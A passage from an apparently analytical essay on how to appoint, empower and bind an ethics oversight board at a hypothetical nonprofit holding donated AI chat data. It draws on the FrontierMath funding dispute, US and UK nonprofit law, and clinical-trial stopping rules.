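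Lay members seem to affect what a committee discusses, and probably how its consent forms read. It is much less clear whether they change which studies it approves. Lidz and colleagues observed only meetings that community members attended, so they could not compare these with meetings held without them. Research on ethics committees has also concentrated on other matters. In *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, the largest group of publications (53%) assessed committees' structures and procedures.

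A focus on consent and confidentiality would be useful to the invented nonprofit, because these are the main problems with donated conversations. Lay members would probably contribute less to a decision about publishing a cyberattack prompt. The nonprofit could help them by making them lead reviewers on some cases and giving them a specific task, such as judging what donors would expect. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* also suggests regularly asking members whether they feel heard, since attendance records don't show this.

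### Ways of appointing members

The first appointments are especially important because the first members may choose their successors. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special formation committee should often make these appointments, since the task takes time and expertise. The invented nonprofit's committee might consist of a director, a data donor and a university research ethicist, and it could disband once it had filled the board's seats.

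The chief executive could make later appointments. They can act quickly and know what the work involves, which helps keep out members who don't understand the organisation. But the board reviews the chief executive's own plans, and few managers would choose a reviewer likely to oppose them. MESA has a similar weakness because the project picks its own advisers.

When the governing board appoints the members, the chief executive cannot choose friendly reviewers. This safeguard fails when the directors themselves support a questionable plan. Crisis Text Line's directors had approved its data sharing with Loris, so they would have had little reason to appoint people who objected to it.

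If the ethics oversight board chooses its own new members, managers and directors cannot change its direction by filling vacancies. Schuett and colleagues report that this is the usual method for later appointments, and the trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors also select their own successors. However, people tend to choose others like themselves, so a board that starts with too many privacy lawyers may still have too many ten years later, and nobody outside the board can correct this.

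An outside body, such as a university ethics centre or a digital rights group, might appoint a critic the organisation would have avoided. But the organisation usually decides which outside bodies to ask, and those bodies may put little effort into finding a member or depend on money from AI companies.

Drawing lots among data donors stops anyone from picking only the grateful ones, but the draw won't be fully representative because many donors will decline to serve. Two people are also a small sample. If one donor in ten has turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis, a draw of two has only a 19% chance of including such a person. A donor who serves publicly also reveals that their chats are in the collection. If the nonprofit kept no addresses, it would have to advertise for donors willing to enter the draw.

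The invented nonprofit could combine these methods so that nobody appoints a majority of the seven members. The governing board might appoint the privacy lawyer and the AI security expert, while the ethics oversight board might appoint the research ethicist and the psychologist. An outside body could appoint the lay member, and a random draw could fill the two donor seats. This is a lot of procedure for a small organisation, and no real nonprofit that collects data about AI appears to fill an ethics oversight board this way.

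### Terms, removal and pay

Fixed terms bring in new members without dismissing anyone. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, serve for three years and can be reappointed twice. If a charter also staggers the terms, only some seats open each year, which slows any attempt to take control of the board.

Staggered terms slow a takeover of the board. Suppose nine members serve three-year terms, with three ending each year. A hostile appointer, such as a new chief executive who can fill every vacancy, would have filled three seats after the first round and six, a majority, after the second. The remaining members would have the year between rounds to warn donors or the press. If all nine members had one-year terms, the appointer could replace everyone in a single round.

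Even with staggered terms, if two of the original members resigned in protest after the first round of appointments, the appointer could fill their seats and have a majority of five without waiting for the second round. The charter could prevent this by letting the remaining members fill any seat that becomes vacant early. Members who want another term may also try to please the appointer, which is a reason to allow only one term or have someone else decide on renewals.

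Terms of office do not protect members if the appointer can dismiss them at will. Schuett and colleagues recommend that removal require both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and that nobody lose their seat because of how they decided a case. At the invented nonprofit, the reasons might include leaking a donated conversation, hiding a financial interest or missing several meetings in a row. Five of the other six members would have to agree to the removal after hearing the member's reply. However, members may protect a colleague who ought to leave.

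An unpaid board favours people whose employers let them attend during working hours, and AI companies may be among the employers most willing to allow this. Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, paid members of its former ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting. At that rate, seven members who met four times a year would cost the invented nonprofit $175,000, almost 6% of its budget. A fee of $500 a meeting would cost $14,000 and give members less reason to fear losing their seats. Lay members should receive the same fee as the experts.

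Schuett and colleagues warn that an organisation can use a board's funding as leverage, and prefer that it fund the board indirectly. Meta, for example, pays several years of funding in advance into a trust that funds its Oversight Board. The invented nonprofit could do something similar by setting aside three years of fees, or $42,000, from money that does not come from the AI company.

### Conflicts of interest in AI

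Independent AI experts are hard to find because many of the people who understand the technology best work for AI companies, advise them or own their shares. Nonprofits also have growing ties to the industry. Varela's *Should Nonprofits Accept Claude Corps Fellows and Other AI Industry Gifts?* describes grants and free staff worth hundreds of millions of dollars. One source is Anthropic's Claude Corps, a $150 million programme that offers nonprofits trained fellows, grants and AI tools.

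Some ties are indirect. The OpenAI Foundation has assets of about $130 billion and remains closely linked to the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). A researcher with a grant from the foundation could truthfully say they had never received money from the company.

Barring everyone with any tie to AI companies would exclude many of the people who can judge a dangerous test result. The invented nonprofit's charter could instead bar only current employees and large shareholders of these companies, and require members with lesser interests, such as recent consulting work, to recuse themselves. Members would declare their jobs, grants, shares and close relatives' interests each year, and again for each case. The nonprofit would publish a summary of these declarations beside each member's name, appointer,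 term and fee.

Board members with ties to a company should also recuse themselves from cases about its rivals. A member who consults for the invented nonprofit's funder has an interest in good test results for the funder's model and bad results for a competing one.

### The FrontierMath case

Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI over the FrontierMath test shows that a funder can obtain special rights without the project's contributors knowing. Epoch wanted unpublished mathematics problems, so that AI models could not have seen the answers in training. It approached several possible funders before reaching the agreement.

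Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It received the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch was to hold back for independent tests. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results. It needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, and permission to reveal publicly that OpenAI was involved.

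The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Epoch announced the test in November 2024, when leading models scored below 2%. On December 20, OpenAI presented its o3 model, which it said had scored just over 25%. That day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, but Epoch did not yet explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

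The LessWrong post drew attention to the arrangement in January 2025. Meyer (2025) identifies its writer as an Epoch contractor in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized in reply and confirmed that OpenAI had access to much of the data. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money, and that Epoch should have insisted on the right to tell contributors. In a later clarification, Epoch added that the agreement had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It had told some of them this, but not all.

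OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on the problems. A written promise would have been easier to enforce, although one contributor asked how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept it. A company can also benefit from a test without training on it, by trying many versions of a model and developing the ones that do best. Some mathematicians might have refused to help with that.

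The scores do not show whether OpenAI gained an unfair advantage. Epoch released its own results for o3 on April 18, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). The model scored about 10%, compared with the 25% claimed earlier (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10*). OpenAI said that o3 was "tuned for speed", so the two results may not be directly comparable.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares results on problems that OpenAI could see in full with results on problems that Epoch had held out. On the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the held-out problems. On the hardest set, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. The hardest set has only 48 problems, so even a gap of 30 percentage points could be due to chance.

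Epoch AI has since acted on its promise to be more open about funding. The results page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. It also reports a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Secrecy may have made such errors harder to find, because few outsiders could check the questions.

Epoch also created a separate test based on unsolved problems. A grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the pilot. Epoch AI announced the pilot in *FrontierMath*, where it promised to sell access to the answer-checking programs to everyone on the same terms. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns the new test, but OpenAI was the only buyer when the full version launched in July 2026.

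Epoch AI has financial ties to the companies whose models it tests. It lists an audit of FrontierMath's data among its 2026 work for OpenAI. It also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio. It discloses both ties, so readers can take them into account. An ethics oversight board would need the same information before it reviewed a contract with an AI company.

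The choice of members could have affected such a board's review of the original contract. A mathematician who had written some of the problems would probably have asked who could see them, while someone appointed by the managers who negotiated the deal might have been reluctant to object. The invented nonprofit should also refuse any agreement that stops it from telling its ethics oversight board who is paying and what they get in return.

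### Recusal and the quorum

Members may not recognise their own conflicts of interest, so the rest of the board should have the final say on recusals. The minutes should record who withdrew and why. *Institutional review boards in Saudi Arabia* surveyed 26 IRBs, 20 of which said their minutes noted when members with conflicts were excluded from a decision.

Recusals can leave a board with too few members to make a decision. Suppose the invented nonprofit's seven-member board has a quorum of four, and recused members do not count towards it. The board must decide whether to publish a dangerous test result about the funder's model. The AI security expert consults for the funder, the privacy lawyer's firm represents it, and the psychologist has a research grant from it. All three withdraw, which leaves exactly four members, so if one of them is ill, the board cannot decide.

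This would happen fairly often. If each member attends nine meetings out of ten, independently of the others, the four members left after recusals will all be present only 66% of the time. Without the recusals, at least four of the seven would attend more than 99% of the time. A company that wanted to delay a decision could cause this by offering work to several members.

To solve the attendance problem, the regular appointers should choose two substitutes before any case arises, so that nobody can pick them for their views on it. One should be a second AI security expert, and both should be checked for ties to the funder. With six people available, at least four would attend about 98% of the time. Lowering the quorum to three would be a worse solution, because two votes could then decide whether to publish. The recused security expert could still answer technical questions before leaving,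 as a recused IRB member may.

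## What powers the board has and what makes them binding

A chief executive may still be able to ignore an ethics oversight board that has good members and a quorum. Suppose the chief executive of the invented nonprofit wants to give a copy of the 20,000 donated conversations to the AI company that funds the nonprofit, and the board objects. The outcome depends on the board's powers and on whether anyone can enforce them.

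### From advice to a veto

If the ethics board has only advisory power, the chief executive can share a data file against its advice. The advice may still have some effect, because a good argument can change the chief executive's mind, and a written warning makes it harder for the governing board to say later that nobody foresaw the problem.

Under a duty to respond, the chief executive can still send the file but must publish the reasons, which is uncomfortable if they would look bad in a newspaper. But the chief executive could wait until months after the company received the data, then publish two bland sentences about balancing benefits and risks. The charter should therefore require the nonprofit to publish its reasons before it acts and to answer each of the board's objections.

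Giving reasons publicly is a problem when the dispute is about a dangerous test result, because a full explanation could reveal what the test found. One clinical trial, on protein in the diet of intensive care patients, required reasons to be given privately. Under the protocol in *The impact of high versus standard enteral protein provision on functional recovery*, a sponsor that rejected the safety board's advice had to send the advice and its reasons to the research ethics committee. The invented nonprofit could likewise send its reasons to a trusted outside security expert.

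A power to delay stops a decision for a fixed time, such as 60 days. OpenAI's safety committee has this kind of power over new models. The chief executive can wait out the delay, but in the meantime donors can withdraw and the governing board can meet. If a company's offer expires after 30 days, a 60-day delay amounts to a veto. The charter should limit how often the board can delay the same decision.

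A veto forbids the chief executive to send the file at all. It normally covers a list of decisions, which at the invented nonprofit might include sharing donated conversations, changing the consent terms and transferring the collection to another organisation. Managers may try to get around the list by describing a decision differently. For example, they could let the company's engineers search the conversations on the nonprofit's computers and say that nothing was shared. The list should therefore cover any arrangement that lets an outsider read or analyse the conversations.

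A veto, like an IRB's refusal, cannot make managers act. If the chief executive decides not to warn donors about a leak, the board has no action to veto. It would need a separate power to require a warning.

An organisation can soften a veto by letting the governing board override it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an override could require the same majority that the ethics board achieved. If the invented nonprofit's seven-member ethics oversight board voted five to two (71%) against sharing the conversations, a five-member governing board would need four votes to override the veto, since three would be only 60%. Overriding a unanimous veto would require a unanimous vote.

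The board may also have the right to start an inquiry on its own initiative, but managers can still answer its questions slowly or claim that a document is confidential. If the board may speak publicly, as UK Biobank's original council could, managers can't stop it from telling donors about the dispute, but they can publish their own account and send the file anyway. Members can also resign in protest, and Schuett and colleagues add that employees may threaten to leave. A mass resignation attracts attention, but it works only once and removes the chief executive's critics.

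### Why directors cannot simply hand over a decision

A veto granted in a charter is not necessarily legally binding. Under US state law, the directors of a nonprofit corporation are responsible for running it and owe it duties of care (making informed decisions) and loyalty (putting its interests before their own). If they let outsiders make a decision that the law assigns to directors, the decision may be invalid and the directors may still be responsible for the result.

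Many state laws follow a model act written by the American Bar Association. Klimon (2019) explains in *Beyond the Board* that the 1987 version lets directors give a committee almost all of their authority. The committee may not approve a merger, sell all the nonprofit's assets or amend its governing documents. The other directors must continue to oversee the nonprofit, although they may rely on a committee that they reasonably believe deserves their confidence. Because only directors may sit on such a committee, an ethics oversight board made up of outsiders does not qualify.

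Organisations often ignore the rule that only directors may sit on these committees. Klimon describes a trade association with nearly 50 trustees and an executive committee of 10, most of whom were not trustees, so the committee had no legal basis for the authority it exercised. The association eventually made the committee its governing board and turned the trustees into delegates, who elected that board and kept a say in some important decisions.

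Some states were more flexible as of 2019, according to Klimon. Minnesota let outsiders sit on committees that held the governing board's powers unless the nonprofit's own documents forbade it. Delaware allowed this if the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation did. Illinois allowed it only for committees involved in choosing directors. California allowed outsiders on certain audit committees, but its attorney general suggested that adding an outsider made the committee advisory. The hypothetical nonprofit's lawyers would therefore need to know where it was incorporated before drafting a veto.

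Another solution is to leave decisions with the directors and give outsiders a say in choosing them, as Anthropic's trust has. California law lets a nonprofit's documents name a "designator", who can appoint and remove directors without being a member of the corporation. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could have the right to appoint one or more directors. A single director could make sure the other directors heard the ethics board's objection, but could not stop them from sending the file.

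### Bylaws, designated bodies and consent to amendments

A governing board that creates an ethics oversight board by ordinary resolution can abolish it the same way. Establishing the ethics board in the bylaws, the nonprofit's internal rules, protects it somewhat better, because directors who break the bylaws act improperly. But the directors of many nonprofits can amend the bylaws themselves. The articles of incorporation, which a nonprofit files with the state, are usually harder to change and are open to the public.

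The 1987 model act allows the articles to give some or all of the governing board's powers to other people. Those people take on the directors' duties, and the directors are relieved of them. About 25 states had adopted that version. The 2008 third edition developed the idea into the "designated body", a group that holds some of the governing board's powers and does not consist only of directors.

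The District of Columbia has adopted this provision as *§ 29–406.12. Designated body*. It lets the articles or bylaws give a designated body some, but not all, of the governing board's powers. Members need not be directors or live in the District. They have the same duties and liabilities as directors for the powers they hold, and the directors are relieved of theirs to the same extent. Klimon reports that a trade association used the provision to give the final say over its auditor to a committee that included outside financial experts.

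If the invented nonprofit were a D.C. corporation, its bylaws could make the ethics oversight board a designated body with sole power to approve outside access to donated conversations. The chief executive could not send the file without the ethics board's approval, even if every director wanted it sent. No nonprofit that collects data about AI appears to have set up an ethics oversight board this way.

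Along with this power, a data donor who joined the board would take on the duties of a director and could be sued for neglecting them. D.C. law extends to members any protection from liability that the articles give directors, but the nonprofit should also check that its insurance covers them. Members would owe these duties to the nonprofit, not to the people whose chats it holds. The nonprofit could include the protection of donors in its stated purposes so that members could refuse a profitable deal for the donors' sake.

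A narrower power might carry lighter duties. Klimon writes that corporate members who vote on a proposal from the directors usually take on no special duty, while those who act in the directors' place do. A court might apply similar reasoning to an ethics oversight board that could only accept or reject the directors' proposals. The bylaws should therefore specify which kind of power they grant.

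A model act has no legal force until a state adopts it, and it is unclear how many states offer designated bodies. In 2019, Klimon knew of no jurisdiction but D.C. that had adopted the model act's third edition. Washington State's law, in force since 2022, is loosely based on that edition but changes it extensively, according to NWSidebar's *What You Need to Know About the Washington Nonprofit Corporation Act* (2021), so the same rule may not apply there. Boyd explains in *The New Model Nonprofit Corporation Act* that the fourth edition keeps designated bodies and also allows advisory committees of non-directors.

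Even a designated body is weak if the directors can remove it from the bylaws before a disputed decision. The 1987 model act addresses this by letting the articles require written approval of amendments from a named person outside the governing board. Klimon gives the example of a hospital founded by a Catholic order and run by a lay governing board, where the head of the order must approve changes to the hospital's governing documents. California also lets outsiders hold a right to approve amendments, mergers and the sale of nearly all assets.

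The third edition dropped the rule about named persons, but D.C. law lets a designated body hold some of the rights of a nonprofit's members, which could include a vote on amendments.

The invented nonprofit might require its directors to get consent before changing anything about the ethics oversight board. Changing the consent requirement would also need consent, because the directors could otherwise repeal it first. But if only the ethics oversight board could consent, a bad board could block its own reform or abolition. A university ethics centre could hold the right to consent instead, as long as it did not depend on money from the same AI company.

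### Contracts, consent forms, grants and trusts

The nonprofit can also make promises to outsiders, who may be able to go to court if it breaks them. For example, it could set up the ethics oversight board as a separate legal entity and sign a contract to follow its decisions. Schuett and colleagues regard this as the way to make an external board's decisions binding, but note that the organisation could still break the contract and accept the liability. If the board sued in time, a court might order the nonprofit not to send the conversations to the company. Once the company had read them, damages would be a poor remedy. The board would also need money for a lawyer.

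A consent form can contain a promise to every donor: "We will not give your conversations to a company unless our ethics oversight board agrees." The directors could not remove this promise for existing donors by amending the bylaws, but its legal force is less certain. A court might treat it as a contract, or might find that a donor who lost no money can recover little. The Federal Trade Commission punishes companies for deceptive privacy promises, but its authority over genuine nonprofits is limited. Some state consumer laws may reach further. Donors can enforce the promise only if they learn that the nonprofit has broken it, so the form should also promise to tell them who receives their data.

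A funder can make following the ethics oversight board's decisions a condition of its grant to the nonprofit. If the nonprofit sends the file against the board's decision, the funder can stop payment or demand money back without having to prove that any donor suffered harm. But the condition normally ends with the grant, and a funder may overlook a breach if it likes the project. The hypothetical nonprofit would also need the condition to come from a funder other than the AI company.

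A separate trust could hold the donated conversations and license the nonprofit to use them for approved studies. The nonprofit's chief executive could not send the company all the conversations, because the nonprofit would not have a complete copy. The trust deed could require the ethics oversight board's approval for each new recipient, and the trust could survive if the nonprofit went bankrupt. Courts do not always treat information as property, so the trust should also control the servers and encryption keys. The trust would be expensive for an organisation with 12 staff, and pointless if the nonprofit kept its own copy.

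### Enforcement by an attorney general

If a US nonprofit breaks its own rules, the state attorney general is often the main official who can take it to court. Attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf and can sue directors who misuse charitable assets. People who benefit from a charity usually have much less ability to sue, and people who donate data may have no more ability than those beneficiaries.

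The details depend on the state. Boyd reports that the third edition of the model act removed most of the earlier provisions on attorneys general because its drafters thought they belonged in a different statute. The ethics oversight board's charter should let members report a serious breach to the attorney general despite any confidentiality agreement.

An attorney general would probably take more interest in a plan to sell the whole collection than in a disagreement over one study. Many offices have few staff for charity cases and may learn of a problem only after the data is gone. The threat of a lawsuit might make directors more careful, but the ethics oversight board could not count on the attorney general to sue.

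### Charity trustees in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the Charities Act 2011 defines charity trustees as the people who have general control and management of a charity's administration, whatever the charity calls them. If an ethics oversight board controlled most of a charity's decisions, its members could legally become trustees without intending to. A veto over a few listed decisions would be less likely to make them trustees.

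Trustees can take advice and delegate work, but they remain responsible for the charity. If the charity is a trust, the Trustee Act 2000 mostly limits delegation to carrying out the trustees' decisions, investing and some fundraising. That list does not include deciding which companies may read donated chats, though the trust's own deed may allow more delegation. For incorporated charities, the constitution or articles matter more. The Charity Commission's model constitution for charitable incorporated organisations requires at least one trustee on every committee with delegated powers.

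Trustees also generally cannot promise to stop using their own judgment. A more secure method is to limit what the charity itself may do. Its articles could forbid it to share donated conversations with a company unless the ethics oversight board consents. The trustees would still decide whether to share, but they would have no power to share without the board's consent.

Amending a charitable company's articles normally takes 75% of its members' votes, but the company can make this clause harder to amend than the rest. The members can still change it if they all agree, and in many charities the trustees are the only members. Making an outside organisation a member as well would stop the trustees from removing the clause on their own.

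The Charity Commission can investigate a charity that breaks its rules, and in serious cases it can remove trustees. It does not normally replace trustees' judgment with its own, so it would be more likely to act on a clear breach of the articles than on a complaint that the trustees ignored good advice. People with a sufficient interest in the charity can sometimes go to court, but they usually need permission first.

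### Stopping rules from clinical trials

In clinical trials, data monitoring committees give outside reviewers influence while leaving the final decision with the organisation. Their members are independent experts who examine a trial's results while it is still running. In many trials, neither the doctors nor the patients know who is receiving the new treatment, so the committee may be the only group that can see that the treatment is causing deaths.

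According to FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a data monitoring committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop a trial, and the sponsor decides. The guidance, which was still a draft in July 2026, advises sponsors to agree on a charter before the trial starts. The charter should include who may attend closed meetings, what data the committee will see, and how to add and remove members.

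*Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 charters, all of which made the committee advisory. Only three set a deadline for the sponsor or trial leaders to respond. Two covered disputes with them: one provided for an outside arbitrator, and the other let the committee disband but forbade its members from announcing their recommendations. Only one charter mentioned protecting members from legal costs. The sample is small and may not be typical, because charters are hard to obtain. When the researchers asked for the charters of 18 Covid-19 trials, they received four.

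These committees also have more outside support than a nonprofit's advisory board. The FDA asks sponsors to report all of a committee's safety recommendations, and four of the 13 charters required someone to inform the research ethics committee. A sponsor that ignored a warning about deaths could therefore soon have to explain itself to people who could stop the trial. If the invented nonprofit ran a study outside the Common Rule, it might never have to explain to anyone else why it ignored its board.

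The nonprofit could more easily copy stopping rules, which state in advance what results will stop or pause a study. Managers agree to the rule before they know whether it will be inconvenient. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* describes a trial of treatment for bowel cancer that had spread within the abdomen. The trial was to end after its first analysis if fewer than half of the patients in the experimental group completed the planned surgery.

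A rule can also require a discussion instead of ending a trial automatically. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins* describes a trial of a multiple sclerosis treatment in which serious events were considered acceptable in up to 4% of patients. The investigators had to consider whether to continue if there were two such events among the first 13 to 27 patients, or 26 among about 500. These thresholds are somewhat higher than 4% because a few extra events can easily occur by chance.

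Suppose the invented nonprofit asks 500 donors to reread their old chats and answer questions about them. It expects 1% of them, or five people, to report distress. If that estimate is right and the reports are independent, there would be 12 or more reports only about 0.5% of the time. The nonprofit could therefore agree to pause the study if it receives 12 reports. That many reports would not prove that the study was harmful, but they would be a good reason to investigate.

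A threshold of 12 rarely causes a false alarm, but it can miss real harm. If the true rate of distress were 2% rather than the 1% the nonprofit expected, the study would reach 12 reports only about 30% of the time. At 3%, it would do so about 82% of the time. With a threshold of nine, the study would pause about 67% of the time if the true rate were 2%, but also about 7% of the time if it were 1%. The FDA says it is usually appropriate to require less proof of harm than of benefit before stopping a trial early. A pause is less disruptive than stopping permanently, so the board might reasonably prefer nine.

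Waiting for 12 reports also makes little sense early in the study. Five reports from the first 100 participants would already be alarming, because the nonprofit expected one. Yao, Zhu and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, describe a test that adjusts the threshold as the study grows. It compares how likely the results would be at an unacceptable rate, here 3%, with how likely they would be at the acceptable rate of 1%. With *r* reports from *n* participants, the ratio is:

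3^*r* × (0.97 ÷ 0.99)^(*n* − *r*)

Each report of distress triples the ratio, because a report is three times as likely at a 3% rate as at 1%. Each participant who reports no distress reduces it by about 2%. If the nonprofit accepts roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the harm, it should pause when the ratio reaches 16 (0.80 ÷ 0.05). With 500 participants, 11 reports give a ratio of about 8, and 12 give about 25.

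| Participants so far | Reports expected at 1% | Reports that would pause the study |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 |
| 250 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 500 | 5 | 12 |

The nonprofit could check after every participant and still have at most a 1 in 16 chance (about 6%) of a needless pause during the whole study. This is higher than the 0.5% for a fixed threshold of 12 because the study has more opportunities to trigger the rule. The calculation also depends on the 1% estimate, which may be a guess. *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials* recommends simulating a study to check that a rule seldom stops it when the rate is acceptable and usually stops it when the rate is unacceptable.

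For the worst events, one case should be enough to halt a study. A vaccine trial described in *Design and preliminary report of a randomized phase IIb clinical trial* planned to halt if 20% of participants had a severe reaction or if even one had a life-threatening or fatal event. The invented nonprofit should similarly pause its study after a single suicide attempt. It should also define distress before the study begins and have someone other than the lead researcher count the reports.

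When a study is paused, someone has to decide quickly whether it can resume. *Exploring the role and function of trial steering committees*, which reports the views of an expert panel, suggests that a trial's leaders be on standby whenever the monitoring committee meets. The hypothetical nonprofit could likewise keep one director on standby. A director who wanted to resume the study against the ethics oversight board's advice should have to give reasons before the next participant took part.

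### Whether the board should have binding power

The case for binding power is that organisations tend to disregard advice when they most need it. If a funder that provides 40% of the budget wants the donated conversations, the chief executive can probably find reasons to disagree with a critical opinion from the board. The University of Zurich's researchers went ahead with their Reddit experiment without following their ethics committee's advice. Schuett and colleagues expect boards with binding power to be more effective and to make an organisation's commitment to ethics more credible, but nobody appears to have tested this by comparing similar organisations.

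A veto can also help the managers it restrains. If the AI company threatens to withdraw its grant unless it receives the file, a chief executive who needs the ethics oversight board's approval can truthfully say that they can't release it alone, whereas one with full control would have to refuse personally. The veto gives the company less reason to press the chief executive, though it may press the board's members instead.

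One objection is that the board's members are unaccountable, because nobody elected them and they will not have to dismiss staff if their veto costs the nonprofit its largest grant. This concern is serious, but it applies to many directors too. Klimon cites a 2015 survey in which 70% of charities had governing boards that chose their own members. Members of a designated body have the same legal duties as directors. Other ethics oversight boards could publish their decisions and reasons, so that donors and journalists can see how they use their power.

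A board of part-time outsiders may also be slow. If it meets four times a year, a request will wait about six weeks on average. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum or voting threshold can bias a board towards inaction, and that a board that cannot call its own emergency meetings may respond too late. A deadline would help, but the charter must also state what happens if the board misses it. If the board has not answered a request to share donated conversations by the deadline, the nonprofit should not share them, because it can share them later but cannot take them back. If the request is to issue a warning that people are in immediate danger, the nonprofit should be allowed to issue it once the deadline passes.

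The hardest objection to answer concerns the directors' legal duties. If the ethics board vetoes a warning about an AI model that helps people attack hospitals, and an attack follows, the directors may be liable for a decision they opposed. They have a good defence if the law has transferred both the power and the responsibility to the ethics board, as D.C. law can. Elsewhere, the charter could let the directors override a veto when a law requires it or someone's life is in danger. An override for any "important interest of the organisation" would be too broad, because the directors could use it to protect the grant.

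Binding power may also make managers less careful. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it. A chief executive might send the board a poorly prepared proposal and, if the board does not veto it, take that as proof that the proposal was safe. The board can discourage this by returning incomplete proposals, but it will not notice every omission.

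These arguments support different powers for different decisions. At the invented nonprofit, there is a strong case for a veto over sharing or transferring donated conversations, because the donors bear the risk, the nonprofit may gain money, and nobody can reverse the decision. A veto over publishing dangerous test results is harder to justify, since secrecy can also hurt people and the board's experts may have ties to the developer. For those results, a single 30-day delay, with an exception for emergencies, would give the board time to object and leave the final decision to the directors. For most other matters, a duty to respond would probably be enough.

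## How cases reach the board and what it needs to decide them

The chief executive of the invented nonprofit could respect every power in the ethics oversight board's charter and still avoid its review by never telling it about a difficult decision. The board therefore needs a way to find cases as well as decide them.

Suppose the nonprofit plans to publish its finding that an AI model helps with a serious cyberattack, and the model belongs to its main funder. The board can delay publication once, for up to 30 days. The directors have the final say, but the nonprofit must publish its reasons if it rejects the board's advice.

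No nonprofit that collects data about AI appears to have published a procedure for such a case, but two British public bodies have published theirs. Their ethics committees can advise on projects but cannot stop them. West Midlands Police has had a data ethics committee since 2019. It advises the chief constable and the elected police and crime commissioner who oversees the force on data analysis and AI tools. The National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee advises the head of the UK's official statistics on new uses of public data.

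A reasonable timetable for the invented nonprofit would be:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Staff confirm the result, tell the developer about the fault and refer the case |
| 2 | The board's secretary and chair decide how much review the case needs |
| 7 | Members receive the papers, and the 30-day delay begins |
| 14 | The board holds a hearing and votes |
| 18 | The board sends its written reasons |
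| 25 | The chief executive responds, and the directors decide |
| 37 | The delay ends, even if the board has not finished |
| 90 | The board checks what happened |

### Referral and triage

Any test in which a model gives substantial help with a serious attack should go to the board, whatever the staff plan to do with the result. If only plans to publish dangerous material triggered a referral, the board would miss the worst case, in which the chief executive hides the result to protect the grant. New contracts with AI companies and requests for donated conversations should also go to the board automatically.

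Cases should reach the board early. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools Deployed in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) notes that police projects often reach ethics committees after forces have invested much time and money in them. By then, managers have a strong reason to resist large changes. To help with this, the nonprofit could register every dangerous-capability test before it starts, which would also make missing results easier to notice.

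If managers alone choose what the board sees, they can keep it busy with harmless cases. Even an established committee can struggle to get a case presented. In 2024, members of the West Midlands committee wanted to discuss a reprimand that the UK's data protection regulator had given the police force. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024) records that the police questioned whether they needed to present the matter, because they were already reporting to an internal audit. A member replied that the committee could still consider the reprimand without them once it was public. A board could not do the same with a result that exists only on the nonprofit's computers.

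Other people should therefore be able to start a case. The Home Office's *Police ethics advisory group* describes a government science ethics committee that may take up issues "on its own initiative". According to West Yorkshire Combined Authority's *Joint Independent Ethics Committee*, members of the public can suggest topics to the local police ethics committee, but the mayor's office, senior police and the committee's chair screen them. At the invented nonprofit, any employee, director or board member could refer a case.

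The board's secretary could also check a random sample of the tests that nobody referred. If there were 40 of these in a year and four should have gone to the board, a sample of ten would have a 70% chance of including at least one of the four. If managers had hidden only one, the chance would fall to 25%, so sampling can't replace the other routes.

A board that gave every referral a full hearing would soon run out of time. The UK Statistics Authority has researchers assess their own projects first, and sends those with a high ethical risk to the National Statistician's committee. The authority's *The Centre for Applied Data Ethics one year on* reports that the self-assessment tool was used for 258 projects in the centre's first year. Self-assessment saves the committee a great deal of work, but researchers may underestimate the risks of their own projects.

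The invented nonprofit's secretary could approve routine cases under rules drawn from earlier decisions, send moderately risky ones to two members, and send the rest to a hearing. The chair should see every risk rating and be able to raise it. The cyberattack result would go straight to a hearing, because nobody can undo publication and the funder has an interest in the outcome.

### Papers, experts and access to staff

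The National Statistician's committee receives its papers at least seven days before a meeting, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee (NSDEC)* (2025). The invented nonprofit's board would need the test method and results, the draft announcement, the options for releasing the material, the grant agreement with the funder, and all correspondence with the funder about the test. Without the grant agreement and the correspondence, members could not tell whether a proposal to wait came from caution or from pressure from the funder.

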